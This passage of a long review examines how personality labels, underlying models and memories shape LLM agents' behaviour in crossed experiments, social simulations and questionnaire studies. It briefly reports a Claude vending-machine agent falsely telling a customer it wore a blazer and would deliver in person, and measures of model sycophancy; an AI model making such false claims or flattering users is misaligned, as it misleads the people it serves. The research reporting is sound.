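Five personality files and five models make 25 combinations, and Wilson and colleagues tried nine of them. We can't tell from their study whether Oracle's file would also cut Claude Opus's output to nine words. A crossed design would test all 25 combinations, with several agents in each and the same session instruction for every agent.

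An invented example shows how to divide up the variation. It has two personality labels and two models, with ten agents for each combination of label and model. The figures are average words per post.

| | Model A | Model B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISTJ | 80 | 180 | 130 |
| ENFJ | 100 | 240 | 170 |
| Average | 90 | 210 | 150 |

The two label averages are each 20 words from the overall average of 150, so the label contributes 20² = 400 to the variance. The model averages are each 60 words away, so the model contributes 60² = 3,600. If the two effects added up, ISTJ agents on model A would write 150 − 20 − 60 = 70 words, but they write 80. Each of the other cells is also off by 10, so the interaction, which is how much the label's effect depends on the model, contributes 10² = 100. If agents in the same cell differ with a standard deviation of 30 words, that adds 30² = 900. The total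 is 5,000, of which the label accounts for 8 percent, the model for 72, the interaction for 2 and differences between identically configured agents for 18.

Now suppose the experimenter also tells the ISTJ agents to write only one short sentence, and both ISTJ cells drop to 10 words. With the other figures unchanged, the label's share rises to 66 percent and the model's falls to 13 percent. Personality now appears to have the largest effect, although the change came from the length instruction and shows nothing new about ISTJs. To measure the effect of a type, the experimenter should put only the type in the instructions and include an unlabelled baseline in the grid.

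Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026), in *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, crossed personality traits with roles (chat partner, salesperson or customer) in a single model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They generated 20 dialogues for each combination and had a language model rate them. An instruction to be extraverted explained about 29 percent of the variation in rated extraversion and the role about 25 percent, with no interaction between them. For conscientiousness, the interaction explained 20 percent, more than either the instruction or the role alone, so the same instruction had quite different effects in different roles.

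Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, took personas from real Moltbook agents and rotated five open-weight models among them in 214 runs of a simulated social network. They measured how many comments an agent's posts received. With two models in the network, the model explained 10.2 percent of the variation and the persona 8.6 percent. With four models, the model explained 31.7 percent and the persona 5.6 percent.

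In the four-model networks, the underlying model explained a large share of the variation mostly because of one system, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, whose posts attracted far more comments than other models' posts. Whether an agent ran on gpt-oss-20b alone explained 28.8 percent of the variation. That model also wrote longer posts, and adjusting for length removed about half of its lead.

Roytburg and Ippolito also trained a classifier to identify the model and persona behind a single post or comment. It was right about the model 92 percent of the time and the persona 33 percent. These figures understate how detectable the persona was, because there were 43 personas to choose from and only five models. When the classifier had all of an agent's posts from a run, it identified the model 80 percent of the time and the persona 73 percent. A classifier sensitive mainly to style identified the model 76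 percent of the time and the persona 22 percent.

The personas consisted of bios and past posts, mostly about subjects such as security audits or platform economics, so it makes sense that they influenced the agents' topics. A Myers-Briggs label supplies no subject matter, so its effect would have to show mainly in style, where the model had the stronger influence.

Other crossed experiments have found the opposite balance. Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025), in *EigenBench*, combined five models with five persona prompts, including a utilitarian, a Taoist and an empathetic one, and had the models judge one another's answers against a written set of values. The persona explained 79 percent of the variation in scores and the model 21 percent. Both the prompts and the scoring concerned values, so the personas bore directly on the outcome, much as Oracle's file did on length. How much of an agent's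 behaviour comes from its personality depends on which personalities and models the experimenter includes and what the experimenter measures, so no single figure applies generally. Models also differ in whom they befriend and which personality type they score as by default, and the balance could be different for each of these.

The effect of a personality description also depends on the model. *ANIMASK* (2026) had six models play characters in simulated stories, with and without the character's description. In about a quarter of decisions, the description and the model's own tendency favoured different actions. In those cases, five of the models followed the description between 54 and 68 percent of the time, but Gemini did so only 36 percent of the time. The analysis left out characters that failed an earlier check of whether the persona was present (17 to 34 percent, depending on the model),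 so these rates may be somewhat high. All of Wilson and colleagues' personality agents ran on a Gemini model. If Gemini 2.5 Flash is similarly resistant to character descriptions, trait language might have had more effect on Claude or GPT.

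## Fifty agents free to choose whom they talk to, run ten times

Wilson and colleagues couldn't check whether their thirteen agents would behave the same way twice, because nobody can rerun the same week on Moltbook. Researchers can make that check in a closed simulation. In November 2026, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues described one in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*. They let fifty agents choose whether, with whom and how to communicate, and ran the simulation ten times from the same starting point.

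The agents have no task or shared goal. Each has a fixed persona, which is a description of an invented person from the Nemotron-Personas collection. Each also has a memory that starts empty and that the agent fills with its own notes. None has a Myers-Briggs type, so the results bear on type labels only indirectly. They are evidence of what a description in the instructions can do once agents have a past and can choose whom they talk to.

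Agents communicate through private messages, shared group workspaces and a public feed similar to X. An agent starts a turn when a notification arrives or after 30 minutes without activity. It can then read, post, reply, send a message, write to its memory or stop. All fifty agents run on Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The ten runs began with identical personas, memories, platforms and schedules. They differed only because of chance in the model's output, which also changes when each agent acts.

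At set times, the program saved a copy of every agent, and the researchers gave personality questionnaires and other tests to the copies. The agents in the running world never received the questions, so the tests couldn't affect what happened next.

### Many contacts, few lasting pairs

Alisch and colleagues count two agents as in contact during an hour if either one messages or mentions the other, or reads something the other wrote. They call a pair sustained after seven consecutive hours of contact. They chose seven because the chance of contact continuing for another hour rises with each hour of contact and levels off near 90 percent after seven hours. Fifty agents make 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 possible pairs.

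In every run, almost all the agents were in contact with others at first, and then most pairs went quiet. A pair with less than seven hours of contact had a 56.5 percent chance of falling silent in the next hour and a 4.2 percent chance of moving into sustained contact. A silent pair had a 1.4 percent chance of resuming contact each hour. Over the 56 hours compared across runs, about 81 pairs per run (6.6 percent of all pairs) reached sustained contact, or roughly three partners per agent.

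Overall figures like these were similar from run to run. Of 37 measures of the network and of agents' behaviour, 32 met the study's criterion for stability, which was a standard deviation across runs of less than 71 percent of the mean. That is a lenient limit, but most measures varied much less. Among the 31 that the researchers plotted, the median standard deviation was 17 percent of the mean. The five that failed measure whether agents tended to link up with others from the same region or with similar attributes. Their averages were close to zero, so they could fail this kind of test even if they hardly varied.

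### How often the same pairs formed again

Which agents paired up was much less predictable than the totals. Alisch and colleagues compared how often the same pairs recurred across runs against two chance baselines. The equal-chance baseline gives each of the 1,225 pairs the same 6.6 percent chance of becoming sustained in any run. But some agents are more sociable than others, and two very sociable agents will often pair up even if they have no particular preference for each other. The sociability baseline accounts for this by shuffling the sustained pairs within each run while keeping each agent's number of partners the same.

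| Runs in which a pair became sustained | Pairs observed | Equal-chance baseline | Sociability baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 174 | 167.9 | 188.8 |
| 3 or more | 56 | 29.5 | 53.3 |
| 4 or more | 23 | 3.5 | 12.2 |
| 5 or more | 6 | 0.3 | 2.2 |

Twenty-three pairs formed in at least four of the ten runs, almost twice as many as sociability alone would produce. The excess was statistically significant at every cutoff for a sustained pair from five to ten hours, but not at four hours.

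However, it involves few pairs. In the published counts, a sustained pair in one run had a 10.9 percent chance of forming again in any other given run, compared with 9.4 percent under the sociability baseline and 6.6 percent under the equal-chance baseline. Of the sustained pairs in an average run, 46 percent formed in none of the other nine.

Most of the 81 sustained pairs in a single run would not have appeared in the next, so one run is weak evidence that two agents bonded because of their personas. The same caution applies to a single refusal, such as agent 34's at the club fair, which may not recur even though the rate of refusal may well be similar in another run.

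Adding more agents to one run doesn't solve this problem, because agents that interact aren't independent. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, put eight copies of one model, each with a private briefing note, through 30 rounds of conversation about how to divide a budget. The copies then answered a short, unrelated Big Five questionnaire, scored on a five-point scale. Their answers had moved from their starting answers by about 0.18 points per trait more than those of copies that had the same notes but no conversation. Zheng and colleagues conclude that each interacting group counts as one observation.

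Copies of the agents that wrote alone, with the same number of model calls, shifted about three-quarters as far as the agents that talked to each other, and the difference was not statistically significant. Much of the shift may come from accumulating text rather than from talking to other agents.

Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *ODD+LLM*, reviewed 28 published simulations and found that 37 percent left the number of runs unclear, so readers can't judge how far chance affected the results. Some researchers do repeat their simulations. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025), for example, reports 30 runs of a simulated technology forum with identical settings.

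### Similar agents did not seek each other out

Personality similarity predicted poorly which pairs lasted. Alisch and colleagues measured it in four ways. Two used agents' scores on batteries of tests, and neither predicted which pairs became sustained (p above 0.75). Pairs with similar persona texts formed slightly more often (p = 0.011). The fourth measure was the distance between two agents' Big Five ratings, which a language model assigned. Each standard deviation of extra distance lowered a pair's odds of becoming sustained by about 13 percent, but this result was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

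The personas may still have influenced who paired up. They were the main difference between agents at the start of every run, so they are the most likely reason that some agents consistently had more partners across runs and a few pairs kept forming. Two agents might suit each other because one often asks for advice and the other likes giving it, which a measure of similarity would not detect.

In Hishiki and colleagues' simulation of moving agents, an agent's own traits also affected how many neighbours it had. When agents remembered one encounter with each neighbour, more agreeable agents tended to have somewhat more neighbours (a correlation of 0.21), and more extraverted ones tended to move further (0.58).

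Agents that choose partners from a list can behave very differently. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *Homophily-induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-based Multi-Agent AI Systems*, gave each new member of a network one attribute, such as a gender or political orientation. They then showed it 50 existing members, listing each one's number of connections and its value for the same attribute, and asked it to pick three. Over more than a million decisions by four models, agents strongly preferred members who shared their attribute, especially political orientation. The paper measured this preference with assortativity, which is 1 if agents link only to others who share their attribute and 0 if they show no preference. GPT-4o Mini's networks scored close to 1 for almost every attribute.

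These agents had only two facts about each candidate, so it isn't surprising that they used both. *Network Formation and Dynamics Among Multi-LLMs* (Papachristou and Yuan, 2024) reports a similar experiment in which agents chose partners who shared their favourite colour about as readily as partners who shared their hobby.

Agents choosing from a list don't always favour similar partners, though. In *Not Birds of a Feather*, Wang, Chiu and colleagues (2026) asked an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 to choose a task partner from six candidates, and told it that all were equally capable. The candidates differed only in their Big Five descriptions. Agents with no personality of their own chose the conscientious candidate in 103 of 150 trials, the open one in 33 and the neurotic one in 14. They never chose the extraverted or the agreeable one.

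When the choosing agent had one of these personalities, it picked a candidate like itself 11.1 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues compare this with the 16.7 percent expected from random choice. But even agents without a personality were far from random in their choices, and if every agent had chosen as they did, the figure would have been 20 percent. Conscientious agents account for almost all of the gap between 11.1 and 20 percent. They chose a conscientious candidate in 28.9 percent of trials, compared with 68.7 percent for agents without a personality, and often explained that they needed someone to generate ideas or catch errors.

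Wang and colleagues' agents were recruiting for a job and Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's were joining a social network, which may explain why the first group avoided similar partners and the second sought them. In both studies, the agents had little information beyond the description. Alisch and colleagues' agents learned about one another from posts and messages, and could drop a contact that led nowhere. A choice from a list therefore shows how a model uses labels when it has little other information, and may be a poor guide to whom an agent would keep talking to. The studies also used different models and attributes, so a fair comparison would have the same agents both choose from a list and interact freely.

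When agents choose whom they talk to, they can also become similar through contact. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) raises this possibility for agents on Chirper, another social network for AI agents. Comparing the agents' persona texts avoids this problem because those texts never change.

### Measuring what agents expressed when they met

Alisch and colleagues found a better predictor than similarity in what two agents wrote around the time of their first contact. They measured it with activation probes. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, as it processes it. A probe is a fixed direction among those numbers that corresponds to some quality, such as sadness. If h is the list of activations for a message and v is the direction, the message's score is

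h · v = Σ hᵢvᵢ

A high score means that the activations resemble those for sad text.

To build the emotion probes, the researchers had GPT-4o write 300 short stories for each of twelve emotions and ran them through Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. The direction for sadness, for example, is the average activation over the sad stories minus the average over all the stories, with patterns that also occur in neutral dialogue removed. The researchers later dropped calm, which was also the name of a trait, leaving eleven emotions.

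Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) derived the 241 trait directions in *The Assistant Axis* by instructing models to show a given trait, asking them questions and averaging the activations over their answers. One of them is the Assistant Axis, which measures how close a model is to its default helpful manner.

The agents ran on Qwen3.5-122B, but the researchers got the probe scores by passing the agents' finished messages through two smaller models. The scores therefore describe the text and are not evidence that the agents had emotions.

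For each pair, the researchers took the scores of everything each agent wrote in the two hours around first contact, including messages to others, and subtracted the average for all agents. This gives two lists of deviations, d_A and d_B. The alignment between them is

(d_A · d_B) / (‖d_A‖ ‖d_B‖)

where ‖d‖ is the length of a list. Alignment is 1 if both agents depart from the average in the same direction and −1 if they depart in opposite directions. With only two emotions, deviations of (2, 1) and (1, 2) have an alignment of 4/5 = 0.8. The length of an agent's list shows how pronounced its expression is, and each pair takes the rank of its less expressive member.

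Pairs whose expression was both aligned and pronounced became sustained at 1.24 times the usual rate when measured by emotion and 1.30 times when measured by trait. Their chance of becoming sustained in a given hour was a little over 5 percent, compared with the usual 4.2 percent. Alignment or pronounced expression alone made almost no difference. Among misaligned pairs, the rate fell to as little as 0.59 times the usual rate.

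Another test in the same study makes this result look less important. The researchers trained a statistical model on nine runs and used it to rank the pairs in the tenth. They scored it by how often it ranked a pair that became sustained above one that didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. The model scored 0.55 using persona similarity and 0.65 using expression. It scored 0.75 using how much the two agents communicated in those two hours, how mutual that communication was and how active the agents had been before. Adding expression to the amount and mutuality of communication improved the score by only 0.001.

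Expression may therefore be a sign of a lively exchange rather than a cause of the bond. Two agents discussing the same bad news, for instance, would probably both score high on sadness. Testing for a causal effect would require re-running first meetings with one agent's messages rewritten in a different tone.

The personas did affect how agents wrote on average. An agent's personality scores at the first checkpoint predicted its average expression on 199 of the 241 trait axes, and extraversion was the best predicted. Krabbe and Shi's judges had trouble telling introverts from extraverts in short dialogues, but a small difference is much easier to detect in averages over ten whole runs.

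Personality scores predicted only 2 of the 11 emotions. Alisch and colleagues take this to mean that personas barely affect emotional tone, but weaker emotion probes may also partly explain the result. They built the emotion directions from averages over long stretches of story but applied them to the activations at the very end of each message, whereas the trait scores average over the whole message.

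Scores for an agent's private reasoning also helped predict how much it would post and message over the next few hours, although text can predict behaviour without accurately explaining it.

### Swapping personas and memories

By the end of a run, two agents differ in their memories as well as their personas. To separate the two effects, Alisch and colleagues added a 51st agent with a strongly authoritarian persona to a separate run. They then made copies that combined one agent's persona with another's memory, and gave each copy 40 tasks that yield 105 measures of behaviour. Each score below is an agent's distance from the centre of the ordinary agents, scaled so that the authoritarian agent's greatest distance is 1. The scores in the two mixed cells are averages over twenty ordinary agents.

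| | Ordinary memory | Authoritarian agent's memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary persona | 0.187 | 0.604 |
| Authoritarian persona | 0.567 | 0.898 |

Alisch and colleagues say both swaps move an agent about 60 percent of the way to its donor. If the gap is measured from the ordinary agents' own average of 0.187, the memory swap covers 59 percent of it and the persona swap covers 53 percent. The difference between the two swaps is small but statistically significant (p = 0.02).

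The persona clearly has its own effect. Changing it while keeping the memory fixed moves the score by 0.38 with an ordinary memory and by 0.29 with the authoritarian agent's memory. But changing only the memory moves the score by 0.42 or 0.33, depending on the persona, so a difference between two agents with different personas and memories can't be attributed to the personas alone.

The persona also affects the memory, because the authoritarian agent wrote its notes under that persona. Part of the effect that the table attributes to memory is therefore a delayed effect of the persona, and a swap test that changes the label only late in a run misses it.

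All twenty swaps used the same donor, whose persona was deliberately extreme. A four-letter type is probably a weaker instruction, so memory could outweigh it by more than in this experiment. The scale also measures distance from the ordinary agents but not the direction, though the mixed agents fall between the two groups in a plot of the results.

The researchers also made swaps inside a running world, this time exchanging conversation history as well as memory. By then the authoritarian agent had fallen silent. An ordinary agent given its memory and history took no actions in 24 hours, compared with 49 when left unchanged. The authoritarian agent took only 4 actions when given the ordinary agent's memory and history.

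Two active agents, Leonard and Jacquelynn, also swapped pasts. With Leonard's past, Jacquelynn sent 1,148 messages instead of 53, and 37 percent of them went to Leonard's former partners. In the unchanged version, Leonard's regular partner, Mary, sent Leonard 574 messages. After the swap, Mary sent Leonard none and began writing to Jacquelynn, though only 30 times.

On average, swapping conversation histories moved an agent 93 percent of the way to its donor's balance of private messages and public posts, while swapping personas moved it 13 percent. Either swap moved the number of actions 54 percent of the way to the donor's. These averages come from only six swaps between two pairs of agents in one world. The conversation history contains the donor's own messages word for word, and a language model tends to continue patterns in its input, so the agents may have been imitating a style as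 much as drawing on remembered events.

### Other models and other personas

Alisch and colleagues repeated the simulation with three other models and three other persona collections. One collection, Twin-2K-500, describes real people based on their survey answers.

| Personas and model | Runs | Sustained partners per agent | Share of sustained contact with main partner | Rate for aligned, pronounced pairs (emotion / trait) |
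|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron, Qwen3.5 | 10 | 3.2 | 58% | 1.29 / 1.35 |
| Nemotron, Llama 4 Scout | 10 | 2.6 | 61% | 1.04 / 1.01 |
| Nemotron, GLM-4.5-Air | 1 | 23 | 13% | 1.17 / 1.24 |
| Nemotron, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1 | 39 | 5% | 0.98 / 1.04 |
| PersonaHub, Qwen3.5 | 5 | about 5 | 47% | 1.20 / 1.19 |
| Anthology, Qwen3.5 | 5 | about 5 | 50% | 1.18 / 1.03 |
| Twin-2K-500, Qwen3.5 | 5 | 13 | 25% | 0.96 / 1.03 |

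The last column gives the rate as a multiple of the usual rate in that set-up. Each multiple is an average over runs, so the figures for the main set-up are slightly higher than the pooled 1.24 and 1.30.

With the same personas, replacing Qwen with Gemini raised the number of sustained partners from about 3 to 39 out of a possible 49. Gemini's agents engaged only shallowly with their world, and because reading a post counts as contact, many of these partners may just have read the same feed every hour. Changing the model still had a larger effect than any change of personas, which raised the number to 13 at most. An agent may therefore keep to a few partners because of its underlying model, whether or not its persona is reserved.

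The main set-up was the only one in which particular pairs formed again across runs more often than the sociability baseline predicts. Llama 4 Scout is the best comparison, because its agents were just as selective and it also had ten runs. No pair formed in four or more of those runs, while the baseline predicts 1.9 such pairs. An excess as large as Qwen's would have produced about 3.7, with about a 2 percent chance of seeing none. The other persona collections showed no excess either, but they had only five runs each and so were unlikely to show one. The main result also disappears when the analysis uses only five of its ten runs.

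Repeating a run shows how much the result varies by chance, but not whether it depends on a detail of the set-up. Downes and colleagues rebuilt a published game in which agents try to agree on a name. Seven of 20 runs settled on the name that agents individually favoured when the instructions had the model answer as an outside observer, and all 20 did when it answered as a player.

Rewording a persona can have a similar effect. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested a plain and a more descriptive version of the same strategic persona. Pairs of agents played a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma 30 times with each version. GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98.2 percent of the time with the plain version and 23.0 percent with the descriptive one. Against fixed computer strategies, the same rewording changed cooperation by an average of 27 percentage points,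 so playing against each other magnified the effect. With DeepSeek agents, playing against each other reduced it. A researcher who ran only one version 30 times would have seen consistent results and had no sign that they depended on the wording.

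## Personality tests given to models: default types and the gap between answers and conduct

Many researchers have given models personality questionnaires, scoring the answers as they would a person's, to describe how the models behave when they aren't assigned a personality. The results are fairly consistent on some traits, but it is much less clear whether they predict how the same models will act.

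### What models score without a label

In *Open Models, Closed Minds?*, La Cava and Tagarelli (2025) gave twelve open-weight models the 60 questions of 16Personalities, the online test that Besta and colleagues also used. The models were available in early 2024 and most had between 7 and 13 billion parameters, so they are small and old by current standards. Each model took the whole test repeatedly, answering the questions one at a time in random order.

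With output randomness set close to zero, the most common result was ENFJ. Mixtral came out as INFJ, Mistral as ESFJ and Vicuna as ENTJ, but every model scored as a J. With more randomness, some models produced several types (Falcon produced twelve), while the Llama models, Gemma and Phi-3 stayed at ENFJ. No model came out as ISTP, INFP or INTP at either setting.

Commercial models of the same period gave similar results, and the four tested were again all J types. Heston and Gillette (2025), in *Large Language Models Demonstrate Distinct Personality Profiles*, tested them in April 2024 with a free questionnaire based on Jung's types. A later review, *A critical analysis of MBTI-based personality profiling with large language models*, lists their results as ENTJ for ChatGPT-3.5, INTJ for Claude 3 Opus, and INFJ for both Gemini Advanced and Grok.

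Newer tests tend to use the Big Five. Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?* (November 2026) reports a study by its psychologists in which seven models, including Gemini 2.5, described themselves as more conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable than 70 people described themselves. The AI Psychometrics Lab's *Synthetic Personality Signatures of Large Language Models Under Stateless Repeated Administration* (2026) also found high conscientiousness and agreeableness in all its chat models, though model families differed in assertiveness and emotional tone. In people, conscientiousness correlates with J and agreeableness with F, so these results fit the older ones reasonably well.

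Training probably explains much of this profile. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared six small base models, trained only to predict text, with versions of the same models trained further to follow instructions. The further-trained versions scored higher on openness and agreeableness and lower on neuroticism, and most of their scores varied less between runs. Developers reward helpful, patient answers, and a model trained that way tends to endorse questionnaire items that describe a helpful, patient person. Extraversion did not differ significantly between the two groups. Training may not push this trait firmly in either direction, which would explain why E/I is less settled than J/P in the lists above.

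### How far an instruction moves the score

La Cava and Tagarelli then told each model that it was a human with a particular type, and described that type's strengths, typical characteristics, careers, relationships and behaviour under stress. They gave the test again, 30 times for each of the 16 types. A model succeeded only if all four letters of its result matched the assigned type.

Four models succeeded more than half the time: SOLAR (78.5 percent), Dolphin (65.4), NeuralChat (57.7) and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 (51.7). Another four scored between 19 and 30 percent. The last four (Mixtral, Mistral, Vicuna and the smaller Llama 2) each scored 6.2 percent.

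A score of 6.2 percent, or one in sixteen, is what we would expect if the instructions had no effect, because a model that always returns the same type will match exactly one of the sixteen. Mistral, for instance, came out as ESFJ every time.

Vicuna scored as ENTJ without a personality description and as ENFJ with any of the sixteen descriptions, so the presence of a description changed its answers but the content didn't. An experimenter who compared only an ISTJ Vicuna with an unlabelled one would have found a difference on the T/F axis and might have attributed it to the ISTJ label, although an ESTP label would have had the same effect. Experiments therefore need a second label as well as an unlabelled baseline.

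When La Cava and Tagarelli also added a suitable profession to the description, nine of the twelve models matched ENFJ almost perfectly. ENFJ was already the usual default, which makes this result less impressive.

The default also limits how far a score can move. When La Cava and Tagarelli instructed Llama 3 to be highly neurotic, its neuroticism score rose by 233 percent to the maximum of 5, so it must have started at 1.5. Instructing it to be highly conscientious did not raise its conscientiousness score, which was already 5. Both scores ended at the maximum, so the difference in how far they moved doesn't show that Llama 3 is especially good at playing neurotic characters or that it ignores instructions to be conscientious.

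These failures occurred in models from 2023 and early 2024. Besta and colleagues had little trouble getting GPT-4o mini to answer as the intended type on three of the four axes, though their prompts contained worked answers.

### The language of the test

A model's default personality also depends on the language of the questions. *Cultural bias or universal traits?* (2026), published in Royal Society Open Science, gave five models a personality test in different languages. The same chatbot could get different results in English, Mandarin and French (Benchmark.pl, *Język zmienia osobowość?*, 2026). The models generally came across as more open-minded in Mandarin (Gouin-Peyrot, *Selon cette nouvelle étude, les chatbots IA changent de "personnalité"*, 2026).

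There are at least two possible explanations. Translation may have slightly changed what the questions mean, and so changed the test. Or the model may draw on different text when it works in Chinese, much of it by and about different people. Translating the Chinese questions back into English and rerunning the test would help separate the two. If the scores stayed at the English level, the wording of the translation would be an unlikely cause.

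The second explanation has some support from tasks other than personality tests. Dolan (2026), in *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently*, describes a study in Nature Human Behaviour in which prompts in Chinese led to responses that focused more on relationships and context, while prompts in English led to more individualistic and analytical ones. An experiment with personality labels therefore needs a baseline in the same language as the labelled runs.

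### Ten agents that started out the same

Memory can change a test result too. In *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality Through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2024) placed ten agents at random on a 50-by-50 grid. All ran on Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and started without a personality or memories, differing only in name and position. At each step, an agent sent a message to any others within five squares, wrote a summary of its situation as its memory, and moved or stayed put.

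The agents took a 93-question Myers-Briggs test before the first step and again after 100 steps.

| | Before | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Types | 9 INFJ, 1 INTJ | 4 ISTJ, 3 ENTJ, 1 ESFJ, 1 ESTJ, 1 ISFJ |
| Extraverted | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Sensing | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Thinking | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Judging | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Takata and colleagues conclude that the agents developed individual personalities through their interactions, and suggest that leader-like and follower-like roles may have emerged.

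The agents' memories clearly affected their answers. Before the first step, when every memory was blank, eight of the ten agents gave identical answers to all 93 questions, but by the end no two agents did. The model was the same at both tests, and the main change was in the text of the prompt, which included the agent's current state and memory. Wiping an agent's memory would therefore presumably return it to something close to the original INFJ.

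However, much of the change was common to the whole group. Eight of the nine F agents became T, and seven of the ten agents moved from N to S. By step 100, agent 0's memory consisted of numbered points about a voting system, rotating leadership and regular check-ins for a joint search for hidden treasure, which the agents had made up. An agent with notes like these in its prompt will probably sound practical and organised in a questionnaire. If the other agents had similar notes, that would explain why most of them shifted the same way, and the shift would have little to do with individuality.

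The remaining differences between agents are hard to interpret because each agent took the test only once at each point. At the start, their answers on E/I, S/N and T/F were close to an even split, so a few changed answers could flip a letter. Suppose that, after 100 steps, those three letters were simply coin tosses and only J was fixed. There would be eight possible types, and ten agents would cover

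8 × (1 − (7/8)¹⁰) ≈ 5.9

of them on average. The agents in the simulation covered five. So the spread of types, which looks like the main evidence for distinct personalities, is no wider than chance could produce.

The identical answers at the start suggest that the answers weren't random. But even an answer that depends reliably on the exact wording of a memory shows nothing lasting about the agent if the next step's summary would have changed it. *Personality testing of large language models* defines personality as relatively stable, consistent and enduring, and one test per agent can't establish any of these. Takata and colleagues could have tested saved copies of each agent at steps 96 to 100, several times each. If agent 3 came out as ENTJ nearly every time and agent 4 as ISTJ, the difference would be worth explaining.

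They repeated the simulation ten times at each of several message ranges. When no messages could get through, the agents still ended up with different types, though there were fewer types. ENTJ was the most common type at every range. Some of the differentiation therefore came from each agent rereading and rewriting its own notes, much as Zheng and colleagues' copies drifted when they wrote alone.

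The study also shows that a default type may mean little. Takata and colleagues used the same version of Llama 2 as La Cava and Tagarelli, but with a different questionnaire and prompt. The model scored as INFJ in one study and ENFJ in the other. Its E/I answers were almost evenly split, so it would be fairer to say that it had no default on that axis.

### The character underneath the label

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), by three researchers at Anthropic, offers one explanation of why a language model has a default personality. The model first learns to predict enormous amounts of text by and about people. Predicting what a character in a novel or a participant in a forum will say next requires some representation of that person's aims, beliefs and temperament, so the model learns to simulate many characters, called personas. Developers then train it further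 on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant". On this account, the further training mostly selects and refines one persona, and a user who talks to a chatbot is talking to that persona.

Some evidence that a model builds its Assistant partly out of human characters comes from behaviour. A Claude model running some vending machines once promised a customer that it would deliver in person and said it was wearing a blazer and tie. Nobody would have trained it to do that, but it makes sense if the model was drawing on human characters. Other evidence comes from patterns of activity inside models that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. Marks and colleagues report that the same patterns operate when a model writes about people and when it produces the Assistant's replies, and that instructions in the prompt can strengthen or weaken them.

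Marks and colleagues don't discuss Myers-Briggs labels, but their account suggests two ways a label might work. It might select a different character, so that the model simulates an ISTJ much as it would simulate one in a story. Or the Assistant might stay in place and act the part. They describe this second possibility as an actor view, and distinguish faithful actors, who stay in character, from unfaithful ones, whose own aims distort the performance. If the label selects a different character, the agent's conduct should fit the label in every situation. If the Assistant is acting, the agent's conduct should fit the label best where it doesn't conflict with the Assistant's traits.

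A third possibility, between these two, is that traits of the Assistant leak into everything the model writes, whichever character is speaking. Marks and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a text in which a coin toss decides whether a user asks for help with a harmless probability problem or with poisoning a city's water supply. The text stopped just before the result of the toss, so the model had to continue in the user's voice, not the Assistant's. It gave the result that led to the harmless task 88 percent of the time and the other result 1 percent of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, it consistently favoured the tasks that the Assistant prefers, while its base model was typically close to 50–50.

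If leakage also affects labelled agents, it should shift their behaviour towards the helpful, agreeable default. A label that resembles the Assistant would then look more successful than one that doesn't, and a "cold" or "selfish" character would come out milder than the experimenter intended. Some earlier results fit this. Keluskar and colleagues' disagreeable Claude agents insulted one another but finished as much of the code as before. The same agents never closed a deal when they bargained, though, so the Assistant's helpfulness didn't show in every task. Qiu's unlabelled Llama agents also defected more than 90 percent of the time, although without a label they should have behaved most like the Assistant.

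The account is hard to test with results like these because it can explain both a weak label effect, through a pull towards the Assistant, and a strong one, through the selection of a new character. A better test would give the same label to a base model and its further-trained version. The base model has no refined Assistant to pull the character back, so if leakage matters, labels far from the Assistant's profile should affect it more. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their account is.

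### Whether the answers predict what a model does

Han and colleagues tested directly whether a model's questionnaire answers tell us how it will behave. They used twelve instruction-tuned models, from small ones with 1.5 billion parameters up to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-235B. Each model answered a Big Five questionnaire and another on self-regulation, which concerns self-control and pursuit of goals. It then went through adapted versions of tasks that psychologists use with people, which gave five measures of behaviour:

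- risk-taking: how many of 32 cards the model chose to turn over, when good cards earned points and bad ones lost them
- stereotyping: how far it paired one social group with good words and another with bad ones
- epistemic honesty: how well its confidence in factual answers matched its accuracy
- self-reflective honesty: whether it gave the same confidence when asked to review an answer
- sycophancy: whether it changed its answer to a moral dilemma after a user disagreed

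Research on people suggests a direction for most links between traits and behaviour on tasks. For example, extraverts tend to take more risks, and people with good self-regulation stereotype less. In the models, only about 24 percent of all trait-task links were statistically significant. Of those, 52 percent went in the same direction as in people, compared with 50 percent expected by chance.

The answers still seem to have carried some information. Of the links between traits and behaviour, 24 percent were significant at the usual threshold, compared with the roughly 5 percent expected if the two were unrelated. That figure may be inflated, because repeated outputs from one model aren't independent. The more interesting failure is in the direction of the links. A high extraversion score may go with some difference in a model's behaviour, but we can't predict that difference from what we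 know about extraverted people.

The analysis also has a weakness. Han and colleagues fitted part of it separately for each model, comparing runs that differed only in the system prompt, the randomness setting and chance. They had already shown that instruction-tuned models give quite stable answers, so personality scores varied little between these runs and couldn't predict much. Psychologists who link extraversion to risk-taking compare different people, but this is a bit like testing one person 27 times and asking whether they take more risks on days when their extraversion score is slightly higher.

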